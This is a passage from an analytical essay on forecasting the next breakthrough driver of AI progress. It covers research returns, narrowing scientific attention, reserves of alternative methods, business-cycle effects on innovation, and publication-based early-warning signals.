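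In a world like this, a large automated workforce with fixed computing power would soon stop making progress, whatever r had been in the past. But the appendix also gives a reason why past values of r may understate the progress possible with fixed computing power. Companies looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If chips became scarce, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

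### From efficiency gains to new drivers

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that r reflects new drivers more than routine improvements, because most of the measured return came from a single change of architecture. Without the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the gains they measured come to 2.6-fold in 11 years, or 9% a year. That would rise to 29% a year if small improvements accounted for everything the study couldn't explain. If effort had grown by 50% a year over that period, r for this routine work would be between 0.2 and 0.6.

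For a forecaster, r also matters less than the debate about it suggests, as long as effort grows mainly because companies hire people and buy chips. The long-run hazard is r·g/s, where g is the growth of effort, so substituting g_A/g_R for r cancels the growth of effort and leaves g_A/s. If effort growth halves, the hazard eventually halves too, whether r is 0.5 or 2. The value of r becomes decisive only when AI does enough of the research for effort to grow with A.

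The remaining formula allows a rough check against past transitions. Suppose efficiency triples every year and new drivers supply 72% of the gain. If drivers arrive every 5.6 years, as they have since 2010 on Alexander's list, each must raise efficiency about 84-fold. That is within the range Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Transformer, 77-fold to 352-fold depending on the computing budget. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the mean wait allows steps from 4.5-fold to more than a billionfold.

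Future returns could differ from past ones because AI labour will probably go to research whose results take few resources to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help more with making models run efficiently than with designing new architectures, where each test takes many resources. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The other part still needs as much as before, so the total falls only to 50.5% of its original level. Efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Measured r would look high during the spurt, but the hazard of a new driver might not have changed.

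The paper doesn't rule out that such narrow work could still lead to a new driver. A system optimizing only its own benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after release, which is roughly what Patel expects the next breakthrough to be.

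## Whether more researchers means a wider search

The hazard equation combines all research into one quantity, E, so it misses any shift of effort from alternatives to the current driver.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 30% of them work on alternatives. If the field grows to 300 researchers while that share falls to 10%, there are still 30 people working on alternatives. A forecaster who counted every researcher and assumed an effort elasticity of 1 would expect the hazard to triple, even though the search for a successor has not grown.

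If the share stops falling, the search is delayed but not permanently slowed. Once the share settles at 10%, work on alternatives grows as fast as the rest of the field. If the field grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the search ends up 3.7 years behind where it would have been with a constant share.

People looking for alternatives can also choose the same ones. If 100 teams each pick one of 100 untested ideas at random, they test about 63 different ideas. If there are 300 teams, but 270 of them choose among ten fashionable ideas and the other 30 pick at random from the remaining 90, they test only about 36.

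The two kinds of work overlap, though. Reasoning training needed strong pretrained models, so people improving the old driver also helped produce the new one. Counting only work on declared alternatives would leave that contribution out.

### Evidence that attention has narrowed

Lu and colleagues argue that each AI breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which researchers would have built the next one. In the growth models of Jones and Kortum, only the number of researchers matters, but Lu and colleagues think it also matters whether those researchers all work on the same thing.

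A study of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 used the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract to measure how unequally researchers distributed their attention. Its measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, even during the deep learning boom, then rose from 2017, reaching 0.33 within eight years. Inequality in citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025.

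Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors as they moved between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 changes of field, 54% ended in AI. The other 46% ended in systems or theory, and most of those authors may have come from AI, so the net movement into AI could be as small as 8% of all changes, or about 70,000. Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career and put the peak probability of moving into AI at "age 31.8". But their regression measures age from an author's first publication, which would make these people quite senior.

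Researchers who move into AI also may not work on the current driver, because the AI category includes evolutionary algorithms, logical reasoning and robot path planning. A database researcher who takes up one of these may widen the search for a new driver.

Research on other topics can grow even as its share of the field falls. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Papers with a language-model keyword rose from under 4% of the total in 2022 to 19% in 2025. But the conferences more than doubled in size, so the number of other papers nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Many of those papers have nothing to do with finding a new driver, but their growth suggests that the field is still working on more than language models.

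### Are breakthroughs exhausting the supply of ideas?

Lu and colleagues' stronger claim is that the share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and fell back each time. They treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counts as new when it first appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead when it fails that test for three years in a row.

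They then fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of living ideas in each period. Ecologists use this curve to describe a population growing towards the largest size its environment can support. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of ideas later fell below the fitted curve. The drop was slight after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer. The number of ideas has begun to bend downwards again since 2022, although Lu and colleagues say the period is too short for a definite conclusion.

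Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. The word "transformer" almost certainly appeared in computer science abstracts long before 2017, because electrical engineers also use it, so the most important idea of the period may not have counted as new. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern using phrases instead of single nouns, which helps with this problem. But a noun can also disappear because researchers adopt a different name for the same thing.

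The fitted ceilings are weaker evidence than the word counts. Each curve, with its decline, has six adjustable parameters, so it can fit almost any six points, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains only six yearly observations. The end of the record is also unreliable, because a noun counts in 2025 only if it appears in ten papers in 2026, and the data stop in December 2025. Unless the final years are left out or corrected, the number of living ideas will seem to level off or fall regardless of what researchers are doing.

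Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis for structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins. New ideas rose and fell around cryo-electron microscopy, which let biologists see molecules in near-atomic detail, and then around AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The pattern is therefore less likely to come only from technology companies' influence on computer science. But a breakthrough can restore variety as well as reduce it. AlphaFold also revived ideas that had almost gone out of use, by giving researchers structures they had been unable to obtain.

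Even if the exhaustion is real, the paper does not estimate how it affects the hazard of the next breakthrough. Its dates give no sign of an effect, since both waits between its three breakthroughs were five years long, even though attention had started to narrow in 2017. However, two waits are far too few to settle the matter. The papers also leave out unpublished work at AI companies, which have most of the computing power needed to test an alternative at scale. Counting publications therefore cannot show whether companies are exploring more or less widely than academics.

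### Bigger fields and disruptive papers

AI is a single field in which many things have changed together since 2017, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the number of researchers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compares fields of different sizes, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects, linked by 1.8 billion citations.

In larger fields, the most-cited papers change less from year to year. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers correlates at 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read rely on famous papers, and that when many new ideas arrive together, they compete for attention and none of them spreads.

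They also measured how disruptive papers are. A paper scores highly if later authors cite it without citing the older work it builds on, as if it had replaced that work. The table gives the share of new papers that score in the top 5% overall. The last column multiplies that share by the number of papers.

| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
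| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, it produces more highly disruptive papers, but their share of all its papers falls sharply. A field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, an elasticity of about 0.4. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers, the elasticity is only about 0.2. These figures combine the effects of crowding and difficulty, because large fields also tend to be older. Chu and Evans found that a field's size has an effect beyond that of time passing, but they cannot rule out other causes.

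Their result on how quickly papers become highly cited is more worrying for a new driver of AI progress. In a small field, a paper that eventually joins the 0.1% most cited typically takes nine years to get there. In the largest fields it takes less than a year, and papers that gather citations slowly at first rarely reach that level. A paper introducing a method that only shows its advantage at large scale could easily gather citations slowly at first.

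### Does AI narrow the search?

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, so their effect on the range of topics studied matters too. The largest study of this effect covers other sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since published in Nature) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of the same size without AI. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

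Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured ground covered by how far each batch of papers spread. A 4.63% contraction in spread is small next to a threefold difference in output, so science as a whole could cover more ground even if each batch covered slightly less. The study also leaves out computer science, deals mostly with machine learning from before language models, and doesn't establish that AI caused the difference. Its best explanation is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. That would hinder the search for a new driver, since an untried method has no data yet.

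*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable. It associates the use of AI with more novel combinations of ideas and more novel subjects, especially when scientists adapt AI to their field instead of simply importing it. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature and finds the evidence on novelty and breakthroughs ambiguous or negative. It also cites a finding that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in physics and chemistry, with correlations above 0.8. If the models' research ideas are as similar as their mistakes, a company would gain little variety by using several of them.

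### Keeping alternatives in reserve

Lu and colleagues think the seeds of the next breakthrough are "almost certainly already in the field", and worry that conferences and universities will overlook them. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also assumes the ideas exist, but he is much less worried. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have. One of them would work, and progress would continue from where it stopped. Unlike the Transformer, the new method wouldn't need years of scaling up, because the computing power would already be there.

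At least some alternatives are public. State space models, for example, process text without comparing every word with every other, so the computation they need grows more slowly as texts get longer. Khanbayov and Kurban found 42 papers on them at the five conferences in 2025, or 0.2% of the total. If Alexander is right, even that small a share could be enough, because the idea only has to remain available until somebody needs it.

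The chance of finding a new driver depends on how varied the reserve of proposals is. Suppose laboratories have 20 proposals, each with an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 64%. With five such proposals it is 23%, and if all 20 are versions of the same idea, it may be little better than 5%. The harm from a narrow search could therefore appear years later, when companies turn to the reserve and find few distinct ideas in it.

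In Alexander's account, the hazard of a new driver also depends on whether the current one is still working. For illustration, suppose the current driver has a 0.15-a-year hazard of stalling, and the hazard of a new driver is 0.05 a year before the stall and 1 a year after it.

| | Mean wait from now | Mean wait after a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.8 years | 1 year |
| The current driver stalls twice as soon | 3.7 years | 1 year |
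| The reserve is poor (hazard of 0.2 after a stall) | 8.8 years | 5 years |

The second row implies that if extra work on the current driver brings it to its limits sooner, the next driver will also arrive sooner, even if nobody spends more on alternatives. Extra work could equally keep the current driver going for longer, which would delay the next one. Either way, the number of researchers would be a poor guide to the hazard, and a forecaster would do better to watch for signs that scaling is failing.

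The Transformer does not fit this account well, because its inventors were trying to improve machine translation, not to rescue a method that had stopped scaling. Alexander also assumes that laboratories will still be able to afford large experiments after a stall, but investors may leave once the current driver disappoints them, as funders did before the AI winters.

### Do slumps bring radical innovation?

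Mensch's claim that slumps trigger innovation rests on a similar idea. He argues that firms neglect radical inventions while existing technology is still profitable, and develop them only when profits fall. *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935* applies the idea to the Great Depression, arguing that firms had spent too many years on innovations that made production more efficient and too few on ones that expanded the economy, until the system became unstable and ready for a new burst of basic innovations.

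The historical evidence for this is poor. Besides the problems with Mensch's list of innovations, the clusters in later and better lists appear to be random. Silverberg also describes work by Jacob Schmookler, who found that innovation follows growing demand, which suggests that it rises in booms rather than slumps. Both could be right, since Mensch was interested in radical innovations and Schmookler used patents, most of which are for incremental improvements. But in Silverberg and Lehnert's analysis, economic growth did not predict later innovation.

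Modern company data give Mensch some support. Research spending and patenting are known to be highest in booms, but Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming argue in *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy* (2019) that these totals don't show a change in what firms are looking for. The published version, *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle* (2022), uses the characteristics of patents to show that firms shift towards exploring new areas in contractions and towards exploiting what they know in expansions. The shift is larger in industries more sensitive to the business cycle.

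A larger share of a smaller budget does not necessarily mean more exploration. If a slump cut research by 20% and raised the exploratory share from 20% to 25%, the amount of exploration would stay the same. A recession also differs from a technology reaching its limits, and either could happen in AI without the other. The patent evidence makes it plausible that companies will turn to alternatives when scaling stalls, but it does not show that they will find one within months.

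### Warning signs in publications

If researchers' interests shift before a new driver arrives, publication data might give some warning. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025. They flagged a topic in 2022 if it met four conditions:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
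- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They then checked which topics "exploded", meaning that the yearly number of papers at least tripled by 2025. Of the 223 topics, 30 exploded, a base rate of 13.5%. The test flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them exploded, so its precision was 27%, twice the base rate. Its recall was 63%, because it flagged 19 of the 30 topics that exploded.

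A topic could triple by raising its share of papers by only about a third, because the conferences themselves grew 2.3-fold over those three years. The test was also only partly blind. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after looking at five past successes, including language models, which surged during the test period.

The bigger problem for forecasting new drivers is that the test predicts which topics will become popular, not which will drive progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a topic a 1% chance of becoming the next driver. Even if the test worked as well for drivers as it does for popular topics, a flag would raise that chance to only 2.3%. The test flagged 126 topics in 2025.

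The test would miss a transition like reasoning training because it can't detect an old method that suddenly becomes useful. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training, grew steadily throughout the period and was too old to qualify as a new topic. "Reasoning" is the strongest candidate on the 2025 list, after growing from 47 papers to 216 in a year. But the test flagged it after the transition, since OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024.

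What researchers write may change earlier than how much they publish. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) tracked the beliefs about modelling that researchers stated in abstracts. For the shift from older language networks to the Transformer, this signal crossed its threshold in early 2016, about five quarters before the Transformer paper appeared in 2017. A standard citation index could not have registered the breakthrough until the second quarter of 2022, about 25 quarters after the signal, but 20 of those quarters arise because the index needs five years of later citations. The five-quarter lead over the paper would still be very useful. In computer vision, however, a different signal gave the warning, so a forecaster would have had to know in advance which one to watch.
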